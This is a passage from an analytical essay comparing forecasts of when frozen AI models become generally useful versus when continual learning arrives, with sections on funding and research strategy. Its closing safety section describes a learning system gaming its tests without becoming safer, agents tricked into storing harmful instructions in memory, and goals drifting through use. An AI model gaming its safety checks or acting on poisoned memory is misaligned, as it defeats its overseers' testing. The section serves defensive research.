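Published figures fall far short of this. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users sent three times as many requests to its large reasoning models as seven months earlier. Across 19 kinds of department, use grew faster where GDPval scores had improved more, with a correlation of 0.34. This is consistent with ability driving adoption, but with so few departments it could easily be chance, and the number of requests doesn't show whether the work got better. McKinsey's flat 37% is also inconclusive, because firms might be getting little from their agents or might be spending the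 gains on the cost of introducing them.

### From tasks to jobs

Frozen models are fairly close to task-level generality in work on well-specified documents and spreadsheets. They are much further from it in design, video and architecture, and in assignments where they have to find the relevant facts among thousands of files. Recent progress has been fast enough that more training and better harnesses could plausibly close much of this gap without continual learning in either sense.

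None of these tests measures whether a model can do a whole job. GDPval excludes conversations with colleagues, the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require contact with the client or teamwork, and neither tracks a worker's performance from one project to the next. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models scored almost perfectly, people would still plan, delegate and check the work, as many programmers do now. *Continual Learning Exam* does link assignments together, and the best system completed fewer than a quarter of its five-part sequences.

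It is too early to blame these results on the lack of continual learning, because today's models often fail early in a job, before they have much to remember. If narrow automation fixes those early failures, employers will see much more clearly how far a frozen model with notes falls short of the editor after six months on the job.

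## Which do forecasters expect first, and why do they disagree?

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of which will come first. The closest is the small LessWrong survey of AI safety researchers, which included a question on how likely the first transformative AIs were to be continual-learning agents. Of the six who answered, four gave a probability above 50%, and three of those gave one above 70%.

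Five of the seven respondents gave a probability below 50% that such agents would be widespread within three years, and three of them gave one below 30%. The two sets of answers are consistent if most respondents thought transformative AI was more than three years away too.

Only six people answered, so the majority would have become a tie if one of them had changed sides. On every forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Some of this disagreement came from the wording of the questions. One respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread agents but would have given about 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected to wait ten to fifteen years, and a third thought the definition was too loose to make a forecast. The survey describes itself as fairly low-effort.

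The answers also concern a later milestone than useful general AI, because the survey's definition of transformative AI includes manual work. AI could do most paid cognitive work years before it meets that definition. If asked about this earlier milestone, the same researchers might well have given lower probabilities that continual learning would come first, since it would have less time to arrive.

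### What markets and panels have asked

The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold don't seem to have a question on which will come first either. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* comes closest, because it covers the timing of continual learning in the strict sense. LMArena ranks models by users' votes. To count, a top-ten model must have a version available to customers that updates its weights automatically during or after their sessions. The updates must also accumulate, and weekly batch training doesn't count.

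In May 2026 the market stood at 57%, but only about a dozen traders had bet on it, using play money. Its companion, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, stood at 25% in March with three traders. The companion's rules still set the deadline at the end of 2027, a year later than its title suggests, so the three traders may have been betting on different deadlines.

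The larger forecasting efforts put dates on general AI instead. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts that spring, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

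The institute's dates are late partly because it defines AGI strictly, as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that did most paid cognitive work but was only an average barrister wouldn't qualify. Useful general AI should therefore come earlier than 2050 even if the panel is right about AGI, though nobody can tell from the forecast how much earlier. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

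### Forecasts with dates

Dwarkesh Patel, unusually, has given dates for both an office milestone and continual learning. In a June 2025 essay, he gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and submit it. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

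Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel hardly disagreed about when AI could do taxes. He expected a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, by about early 2028, and thought this roughly matched Patel's tax milestone. But he gave even odds that human-like learning on the job would follow by the end of 2028. So both men expected AI to handle a week of complicated office work before it could learn as people do, but they disagreed about whether the gap would last months or years.

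In a July 2025 interview, Dario Amodei said that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He cited the precedent of reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning turned out to be enough. He gave no date for solving continual learning, and he spent more of his answer on why AI could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved it. He asked his host to imagine ten million Nobel prize winners who can't read new textbooks. They would have obvious limitations, he said, but would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology.

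That may be true, but breakthroughs in biology are a small part of paid cognitive work. An employer hiring someone to run the accounts department might reasonably prefer a person of ordinary intelligence who could remember the previous month's work.

In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei saw a "good chance" that a single model would learn on the job within a year or two. Patel asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI after six months with each. Amodei guessed one to three years and called this a 50/50 hunch. He also thought broad training and in-context learning would get AI most of the way without continual learning.

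| Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | Even odds by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | The same kind of learning | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents overcome their main weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning | About a decade |
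| Douglas, December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Mowshowitz, February 2026 | Saved skills and context clearly make continual learning good enough | Within the year |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A single model learns on the job | "Good chance" by early 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | An AI editor is as good as a human one after six months | Even odds by 2027–2029 |

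The dates range from 2026 to the mid-2030s, but several of these forecasts could be right at once because they predict different things. Mowshowitz was forecasting useful continual learning in the broad sense, whereas Patel required a system to learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person. Karpathy's estimate of a decade also includes time to fix weaknesses in vision and computer use. He sounded more optimistic about continual learning alone. Transformer reported that he told people the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from it.

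### Forecasts that are now due

Douglas's forecast had about a month left at the end of November 2026, and no public system seems to meet it. Transformer reported early reasons for doubt. Google's Nested Learning had attracted a lot of attention. In this design, some weights change quickly to absorb new information while others change slowly to protect what the model has already learned. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that this would be enough. The largest version had 1.3 billion weights, and Google hadn't tested whether it could acquire new skills in real settings.

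Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought Nested Learning probably just made the model forget a little less. He pointed out that people still had to prepare the data for such models. A human-level learner would have to gather training data from its own experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. No system released in 2026 is known to do this. Cursor's models learn from their users every few hours, but engineers choose the reward, and every user gets the same weights.

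Douglas was less wrong about the direction. A start-up called Trajectory now sells automatic retraining, according to Inc. Russia. A customer connects an open model to Trajectory's software and collects data on the model's performance, which the platform uses to retrain it. Harvey, the legal AI company, uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contracts. If the models keep their earlier abilities, this looks like continual learning in the strict sense, separately for each customer. But the report gives no measurements of how much the models learn or forget.

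Patel made a milder forecast in December 2025, when he said that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Trajectory makes him right about 2026 if companies other than the leading laboratories count.

Mowshowitz's forecast is hard to score because "good enough" depends on the job. Programmers have some reason to agree with him. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, described how Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his old projects, found a data problem he had run into two months earlier, and planned around it. But Asawa and colleagues found that the best system gained from memory only about a quarter of what it could have. By late November, it was still far from clear whether Mowshowitz's claim held for jobs that last months.

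Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken also told Patel in 2025 that, by the end of 2026, an AI would be able to do a user's taxes on request, except for a few borderline expenses. Patel bet against it because an AI might need to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether an attempt had succeeded, which makes practice slow, and because developers have no large stock of recorded computer use to train on. Amodei said in February that scores on one computer-use test had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year, but that models still weren't reliable enough. No public test seems to show that they are now. Optimists have therefore been too early about narrow automation as well as continual learning.

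Outsiders can't rule out that a laboratory has something better in private. One respondent to the LessWrong survey thought continual learning might be closer than the writers imagined, because agents inside the companies may already share a lot through common code and files of saved skills. Amodei says everyone would know if a laboratory had what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thinks a laboratory could hide one.

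### Why two dates don't give an order

Patel's median dates of 2028 and 2032 don't show how likely he thinks narrow automation is to come first. Two medians, even from the same person, don't determine the probability that one event will happen before the other.

Suppose a forecaster considers only two possible dates for each development. Useful general AI arrives in 2027 (40%) or 2031 (60%). Continual learning arrives in 2030 (55%) or 2040 (45%). The median is 2031 for useful general AI and 2030 for continual learning, so it looks as if continual learning will probably come first. The four combinations tell a different story:

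| | Continual learning in 2030 (55%) | Continual learning in 2040 (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful general AI in 2027 (40%) | Useful general AI first | Useful general AI first |
| Useful general AI in 2031 (60%) | Continual learning first | Useful general AI first |

Continual learning comes first in only one combination of the two dates. If the dates are independent, that combination has a probability of 0.60 × 0.55 = 33%, so useful general AI comes first 67% of the time, even though its median date is later.

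The dates may not be independent, though, because fast progress in AI could tend to bring both developments forward. In the extreme case, continual learning arrives in 2030 whenever useful general AI arrives in 2027. This combination accounts for 40 of the 55 percentage points for 2030, leaving only 15 for the combination in which continual learning comes first.

Suppose instead that an early date for one goes with a late date for the other. In the extreme case, continual learning arrives in 2030 only if useful general AI arrives in 2031, so continual learning comes first 55% of the time. The probability rises from 15% to 55% even though the separate forecasts stay the same.

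Patel says the computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and argues that this can't continue past 2030 because chips, electricity and money will run short. He therefore thinks AGI will probably come either this decade or much later. If he is right, a slowdown would delay both useful general AI and continual learning.

Early success for narrow automation could also delay continual learning. Samuel Hammond, another writer on AI policy, argued in February 2026 that companies may have little to gain from true continual learning as long as they keep releasing better models every few months. If frozen models become useful enough, companies may have less incentive to solve the harder problem.

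A forecaster's theory can matter more than their dates in determining which they expect first. Patel thinks AI can't hold whole jobs without learning on the job, so on his view job-level generality can't come before continual learning, whatever year either arrives. His 2028 date for AI doing taxes is consistent with this, because a tax return is a single project that ends after a week.

### Could automated research close the gap?

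Kokotajlo's forecast depends on a chain of events that narrow automation could start, because code is easy to check. A superhuman coder speeds up AI research until AI does all the research itself, which speeds it up further. An advance that would have come in 2032 at the normal pace then comes in 2028.

If the superhuman coder arrives in early 2028, the chain requires at least four years of ordinary progress in less than one, so research must run at more than four times its normal speed on average. Automating a share *s* of research time speeds research up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so a fourfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 75% of that time, even if it does its part instantly. Research time includes waiting for experiments. A superhuman coder could write a training program in a minute and still have to wait a week for the result.

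Even simple ideas can take a long time to work in practice. Patel notes that OpenAI took nearly two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, its first reasoning model, even though the idea behind it, training on problems with checkable answers, sounds simple. He concludes that people underestimate how hard computer use will be. He doesn't extend the argument to continual learning, but the same caution seems reasonable there, since researchers still disagree about what is missing. Kokotajlo could reply that much of those two years went into engineering and debugging, work he expects AI to take over. Patel doubts that a system that can't learn on the job could do such research at all.

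Figures from the laboratories show AI's share of the work growing fast but still far below 75%. In Patel's February interview, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel brought up a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. He also wondered why the company with the best coding model never pulled ahead for long. Amodei answered that a 5% gain was too small to notice among everything else, and that the advantage had only begun to matter.

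In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the 26% were a share of research time and Claude did that part instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Claude may need help to finish work it leads. The rise is still remarkable, but the remaining work is probably the hardest to automate, so extending it in a straight line would give a poor forecast.

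*2025 in AI predictions* records a guess from the researcher known as davidad that AI would probably be improving its own algorithms in a closed loop by December 2026. That date now looks too early, because people were still leading about three-quarters of the work at Anthropic in August.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that over half of those successes needed human intervention. If the two figures cover the same tasks, the agents finish fewer than 18% alone.

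Both companies were measuring themselves, but Kirgis and colleagues provided an outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

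Two papers are a very small sample, but they suggest that AI can take over the programming in a research project well before it has the judgment to produce a result that experts accept. That supports the start of Kokotajlo's chain but casts doubt on how quickly the rest would follow. It isn't clear evidence for Patel's view, because an agent can show poor judgment before it has had anything to learn on the job.

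Continual learning may also be unusually well suited to automated research. Much of the work is training small models on a series of tasks and measuring what they remember, which an agent can do thousands of times and check automatically. But a method that works on an eight-billion-parameter model may fail on a leading one, and it takes months to find out whether an AI editor is still improving in its sixth month. Automated research might therefore produce good candidates quickly but take much longer to confirm that one works.

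### How long could one exist without the other?

In his reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that people learn mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and then learning a lot from it. AI is less reliable at judging its own work, especially when it is being trained to get a good verdict, and it learns less from each attempt. He regards these as differences of degree, not signs of a mysterious human ability that AI lacks, and both are shrinking. Continual learning is therefore more likely to improve slowly, while people argue for years about whether it is here, than to arrive suddenly.

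Greenblatt also argues that AI with fully human learning ability would quickly go far beyond people. He estimates that a brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or roughly 3,300 times as many. If a system learned as much as a person from each example, using similar computation, developers could immediately give it thousands of lifetimes of learning.

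Patel reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If a model could learn on the job, copies of it could work in every occupation at once and pool what they learned, so it might become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. Greenblatt replies that this could take longer if such learning uses a lot of computing power.

If they are roughly right, useful general AI would probably follow soon after human-level continual learning, because the system could learn the remaining jobs by itself. But if useful general AI comes first, continual learning in the strict sense might follow within months, as Kokotajlo expects, or take a decade or more. So if one arrives long before the other, the first is much more likely to be useful general AI, in the form of capable frozen models.

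Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, expects AGI and continual learning to arrive together. He thinks AGI will very probably use algorithms that resemble the brain's and differ completely from those of today's language models. Such a system would learn the same way during training and after deployment. Even if AGI came this way, language models could take over most paid cognitive work first.

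### What today's failures say about the future

Forecasters also disagree about how to use the evidence. In an Epoch AI newsletter titled *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) warns against assuming that future AI will be a better version of today's. In 2016, Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images, the abilities that people talked about most by 2025.

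Erdil's economic example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of American work exposed to language models, which he put at 20%, by the 23% of visual tasks that Svanberg and colleagues, cited earlier, had found profitable to automate. That gives 4.6% of work, and saving about 15% of its total cost adds up to less than 1% of output. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for a slightly improved chatbot, but it assumes that AI will not learn to do anything new in a decade.

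He does think past trends are useful for tasks that AI already does with some competence. For tasks it can't do at all, he recommends reasoning from how hard the problem is, such as how much computing power and data it would need. By this reasoning, forecasters can extrapolate fairly well from models' progress on spreadsheets and legal memos. They should be much less certain about continual learning in the strict sense, because today's near-zero scores are consistent with a breakthrough next year or in twenty years. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues more optimistically that recent research puts weight updates closer than most people assume.

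Another rough forecast starts from how difficult the problem is. Erdil supposes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's might take anything up to the 10⁴⁵ operations available to evolution. He estimates that researchers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far and will multiply their total by about a thousand by 2030. That is three tenfold increases out of the 15 to 19 needed to reach 10⁴⁵. If each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, the chance of success by 2030 is 16–20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives 10%.

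The 10% is little more than an illustration, because it assumes that each tenfold increase is equally promising, which the evidence doesn't establish. Erdil himself thinks the real chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for worse algorithms by spending more on training and spreading the cost across all the copies they sell. He expects developers to build the first human-level systems this way. If they do, useful general AI would arrive while AI still learned less efficiently than people, much as defenders of narrow automation predict.

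Amodei expects something similar. In the February interview, he compared reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He thinks reinforcement learning will also begin to generalise as developers add more kinds of practice task, and says Anthropic isn't trying to teach its models every skill separately. But he says he is a little uncertain about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

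In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), recorded in July, the podcaster Rob Wiblin ranks the gap between clean tasks and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure this gap are odd experiments, such as a real café and a shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A forecaster who expects broader training to close the gap has good reason to think frozen models will become generally useful before continual learning arrives. One who thinks the gap exists because models can't learn from last week's mistakes should expect continual learning to come first, at least for whole jobs.

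Laboratories could also determine the order by withholding continual learning. Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that he doubted continual learning was necessary, and that one way to make AI safe might be not to let it learn continually. He thought an international treaty might include such a limit, though he was sceptical. A respondent to the LessWrong survey believes laboratories already withhold continual learning out of caution, since they can't control what users would teach a model. Frozen models might then do most paid cognitive work for years after researchers had learned how to update them safely enough for use in a laboratory, but not for public release.

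## What does this imply for research investment?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI labs' spending contradicts their forecasts. In his December 2025 essay, he said he was confused by people who expect AGI soon and also welcome the growth of training on checkable tasks. In his view, building thousands of training environments makes sense only if models won't soon learn on the job.

Patel sees the same tension in robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so he concludes that the hardware is good enough and the learning algorithm is missing. Without it, companies have to gather practice data in a thousand different homes before a robot can fold laundry.

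This is good evidence that current methods learn slowly, but a company that expects a better algorithm might still be right to pay for practice environments now. One reason is that an environment may earn back its cost before anything replaces it. In the earlier example of reconciling bank accounts, the environment earned back its cost in about a week.

Training in these environments may also produce the basic ability that later learning needs. In Patel's February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei placed pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and what a person learns on the spot. A child's brain starts with structure from evolution, whereas a language model starts with random weights. On this view, environments supply some of the preparation needed to learn quickly. The analogy is loose, and Amodei said he couldn't fully explain why models need so much more data than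 people. But Patel accepts part of the conclusion, since he expects such training to produce agents competent enough to start real work and learn from it.

Finally, spending on environments protects a laboratory if continual learning is delayed. Amodei saw only a "good chance" of continual learning within a year or two. If it did not arrive until 2032, a laboratory that had stopped adding skills in the meantime would have lost years of sales.

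### What an environment is worth

Suppose an environment earns a laboratory *v* a year in extra profit until continual learning replaces it. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which this could happen, and *r* the discount rate, which makes later money count for less. The chance that the environment still earns money after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and a dollar earned then is worth e^(−*rt*) today. Adding up the expected earnings over all future years gives

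value today = *v* ÷ (*r* + *h*)

The environment is worth $3.3 million if *v* is $1 million, *r* is 10% and *h* is 20%, but only $1.4 million if *h* is 60%. A laboratory should therefore pay $2 million for it only in the first case.

A rate of 20% means even odds of replacement within about three and a half years, and 60% means even odds within 14 months. The $2 million environment breaks even when *h* is 40%, which means even odds of replacement within 21 months.

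Whether a laboratory is inconsistent therefore depends on when it expects continual learning. When Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028, that was three and a half years away, so his *h* was about 20%. Amodei's hunch about an AI video editor implies roughly 35%, which makes the environment worth $2.2 million. Both men could expect continual learning soon and still build the environment. Patel's charge applies to someone who expects continual learning within a year and still pays for environments that need two years to earn back their cost. If the environment cost only $500,000, even that person should build it.

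The formula assumes that *h* stays the same every year. Kokotajlo expects most of the chance to come after AI has automated much of AI research, which would make the first years of earnings safer than the formula implies. But profits can also shrink for other reasons, such as competitors training their models in the same skill. If competition reduces profits at a rate of 30% a year, the denominator grows by 0.3, and the environment is worth only $1.7 million even with *h* at 20%. For a laboratory with close competitors, competition may matter more than continual learning.

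An environment may also keep some value after models can learn on the job. For example, a simulated office with a reliable checker can be used to test whether a model that keeps changing still does its old work properly. If the environment is worth *S* when continual learning arrives, its value today rises by *S* × *h* ÷ (*r* + *h*). With *h* at 60%, an *S* of about $670,000 would bring the environment's total value today to $2 million, enough to cover its cost.

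At least one company already uses environments this way. RELAI (2026), which sells software for improving AI agents, announced a product that turns an agent's failures into environments and checks every proposed change against all the earlier environments. The company reports that a financial agent's score rose from 39% to 80%. That is the seller's own figure, and an agent could score well on a growing set of tests without getting better at new work.

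### Who is funding the alternative

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, left the company in January 2026. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reports his complaint that a model has no very good way to update its knowledge after it fails. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026), citing Wired, reports that he had trouble getting resources for his next projects at OpenAI and disagreed with the chief scientist about research direction.

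Jerry Tworek's new company, Core Automation, wants to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning. It plans to start by automating its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It is therefore betting on continual learning and on automated research, the route by which Kokotajlo expects narrow automation to produce it.

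Reported figures for Core Automation's funding include both money raised and money sought. Rzeczpospolita reported in January that the company was looking for $500 million to $1 billion. Its first round raised $100 million, according to *Core Automation*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. In August, Axios (2026) reported a filing with the American securities regulator showing that the company hoped to raise up to $500 million in new funding.

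Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported the launch in July but gave no funding figure. Sutton and Javed's long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

Some of the money for "continual learning" supports systems whose core weights don't change. For example, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) describes a method from Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, in which a model chooses from a collection of adapters depending on the user's question. Somebody still has to train each adapter on a small dataset, so this method is rather close to narrow automation. Tech.eu's *kausable raises €12M to rethink how AI learns* (2026) describes a German company that trains a model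 once and has it learn new tasks from a handful of examples. Unless the system also retains what it learns, that would be improved in-context learning, not continual learning in either sense.

Trajectory's retraining software, which Harvey uses, does change the model's weights. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) explains how this works for Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants. When an assistant can't resolve a query and hands it to a person, Trajectory uses the case in the next round of training. Experts such as lawyers and doctors can define what counts as good work, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. They do much the same when they write rubrics for training environments, so this kind of continual learning still needs people to do preparatory work in each field.

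Noeri's systems are supposed to analyse their own errors, correct their instructions and retrain individual models where necessary, with the customer's staff approving the changes. Inc. Russia reports a claim by Yejin Choi, a co-founder of Noeri, that a small specialised system beat GPT-5 on one research group's tasks, but notes that the company has published no independent comparison. NeoCognition (2026) promises agents that specialise on the job without extensive manual customisation. Flapping Airplanes is working on the related problem of sample efficiency. According to The Decoder, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models.

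| Company | Reported funding | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Early 2026 | The Decoder |
| Noeri | $110 million | November 2026 | Inc. Russia |
| Core Automation | $100 million | 2026 | Sacra |
| Trajectory | $60 million in two rounds | May and November 2026 | Infobae, UA.News |
| Adaption Labs | $50 million | February 2026 | Kahn |
| NeoCognition | $40 million | April 2026 | NeoCognition |
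| kausable | €12 million | July 2026 | Tech.eu |
| RELAI | $6.9 million | June 2026 | RELAI |

These sums total roughly $560 million, a little over half of what Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments in one year. The comparison leaves out companies with broader aims, some of them much richer. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Yann LeCun, who called for a new architecture in March, also has his own company, AMI Labs.

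It also leaves out the large laboratories' own research. Amodei said that Anthropic is working on continual learning and that several approaches look possible, including longer context windows. Google is working on it too, in its Nested Learning project. Neither company publishes a budget for this work, so outsiders can't tell whether the industry spends more on environments or on continual learning.

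### A laboratory

A laboratory can follow both routes. The present-value calculation is another reason to start with environments for widely used skills, because continual learning would probably first replace the environments built for one customer's habits.

The laboratory also doesn't have to commit for long, because contracts for environments often run by the quarter. Data centres require longer commitments. In the same interview, Amodei said that companies have to reserve them a year or two ahead, and that misjudging revenue growth by a single year could bankrupt a company. If continual learning starts to work, a laboratory can stop ordering environments within months and lose little.

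How much a laboratory should spend on continual learning depends partly on whether the first one to succeed would stay ahead. Patel expects that it wouldn't, because other laboratories could try the new feature, work out how it was done and soon copy it. He also expects diminishing returns from experience, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work and the next thousand much less. If an agent's error rate fell by 20% each time the number of deployed agents grew tenfold, a competitor with a tenth as many agents would make only 25% more errors.

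If Patel is right, a laboratory does not need to be the first to solve continual learning, but it needs researchers who understand the problem well enough to copy a solution quickly. His main evidence is that earlier supposed advantages, such as having more chatbot users, did little to reduce competition. Learning on the job could be different if customers' accumulated experience made it hard for them to change suppliers, and the case for developing it first would then be much stronger.

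Some of the methods used for domain-by-domain training could also remain useful if models learn continually. Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that specialised agents might learn on the job and send what they learned to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. Laboratories already merge specialist models into one, so they would mainly have to change how the specialists acquire their skills.

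### A firm buying AI

A firm that buys AI has to consider new releases as well as continual learning. Kahn writes that fine-tuning a model for a particular use can cost millions of dollars, and that carefully written prompts often stop working when a new version appears. Suppose a fine-tuned model saves a firm $500,000 a year compared with an ordinary one, and new releases overtake it at a rate of one a year. With *r* at 10%, the same formula gives the fine-tuning a value of $500,000 ÷ 1.1, or about $455,000, so the firm shouldn't pay $1 million for it.

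Good records can stay useful as models change, because a frozen model can read them now and a future model could train on them. Amodei told Patel that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel thought this was because programmers keep so much of what they know in the code, where the model can read it, and that few other jobs have such a record. If he is right, a firm can make other work more like programming by writing down what people decided and why. For example, a podcast host could save each rejected cut, along with his comments and the version he published.

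Before paying extra for a system that learns, a firm should run a reset control on its own work, but a small trial can mislead. Suppose the system's true success rate is 60% when its memory is reset and 70% when its memory is kept. With 100 separate tasks in each run, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the firm could easily miss the improvement. With 400 tasks in each, the margin falls to about 7 points. A bank can run that many tasks, but a host with fifty episodes a year can't and would have to rely on somebody else's tests.

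### A public research funder

If competitors can quickly copy a breakthrough, the company that pays for it receives only part of the benefit. That is the usual argument for public research funding, and it applied well to Sutton's earlier work. He moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, during what he described in the Sequoia Capital interview as an AI winter, and built up reinforcement learning there when few companies wanted it.

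The argument is weaker now for the companies in the table, because they already attract investors. A public grant of $5 million would increase their combined funding by less than 1%. The same grant would make a much bigger difference in testing, where it would pay for the expert time on roughly sixteen benchmarks the size of Poeltl and colleagues' spreadsheet benchmark. That benchmark took 2,095 person-hours, which would cost about $314,000 at an assumed $150 an hour.

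Public funders could support three kinds of work that would be useful whichever development comes first:

- **Sample efficiency.** A method that needs half as many attempts would cut the cost of practice in an environment. It would also bring one customer's corrections closer to being enough to train on.
- **Long tests with reset controls.** Agents would do real jobs for six months. The results would show buyers what stored notes are worth today and give researchers a baseline for weight updates.
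- **Transfer studies.** Researchers would train an open model in ten fields, test it in twenty others, then add ten more training fields and test it again in the same twenty. If the scores in those twenty kept rising, laboratories would have good reason to build more environments. If they levelled off, learning on the job would be more urgent.

Companies have less reason to publish such results. A laboratory may know how well its training transfers but have reason to keep this private, because it helps the laboratory decide what to buy. A company that sells memory software has little to gain from publishing a test that shows the memory makes no difference. A public funder could require publication in either case.

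### A safety researcher

A safety test's results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Suppose a tester examines weights θₙ and stored notes sₙ. After a month of work, the customer may be using θₙ₊₃₀ and sₙ₊₃₀, which nobody has tested. Even with frozen weights, new notes can change an agent's behaviour, for instance if someone tricks it into saving a harmful instruction. A system that keeps changing therefore needs repeated tests of the model and its notes together.

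Small risks add up when updates are frequent. If each daily update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault within a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. A weekly test that reliably caught the fault would find it after three or four days on average, so the developer would also need a way to go back to an earlier version.

A provider with separate versions for 100,000 customers could test a random sample instead of all of them. If 300 versions all passed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were faulty, but that could still leave up to about 1,000 customers with faulty versions. Sampling is good for finding common faults, but the provider would need to check every update for rare and dangerous ones.

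Developers can run such checks before an update takes effect, as RELAI says it does, or have people approve each change, as Noeri plans to. But a system that learns from its test results may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer, so developers should keep some tests secret and never use their results in training. Human approval works only if the reviewers understand the changes. They can read an edited instruction, but they can't tell what an update to millions of weights does without further tests.

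All the safety researchers who answered the LessWrong survey expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to train harmful behaviour into a model. Eight of nine expected agents built on language models to reflect on their goals once they could learn continually, though only three of seven expected this to change the goals of early transformative systems significantly. If an agent's goals can change through use, repeated tests have to cover its goals as well as its abilities.

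The respondents also suggested that developers might correct small faults more easily in a system that keeps learning, or steer it by adding examples labelled as good or bad behaviour to its memory. Researchers could test this use of memory on today's agents because it doesn't require changing the weights.

Everyone who answered the question thought further conceptual work on what continual learning is and which risks it creates would be valuable for safety. For example, safety rules written only for weight updates would not cover an agent that changes through its notes.

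Survey respondents were generally doubtful about trying to steer which continual learning methods develop first. The aim would be to speed up safer methods, perhaps those whose stored lessons people can read, so that developers adopt them before riskier ones. One respondent argued that a method either is better or it isn't, and that so many people are looking for ways to build continual learning that a safety researcher is unlikely to make the difference. The proposals changed substantially after the survey, so it is unclear whether these doubts apply to the new ones. But the objection fits the funding figures, which show that investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into competing methods. A safety researcher has a better chance of influencing how companies test those methods than which one they choose.
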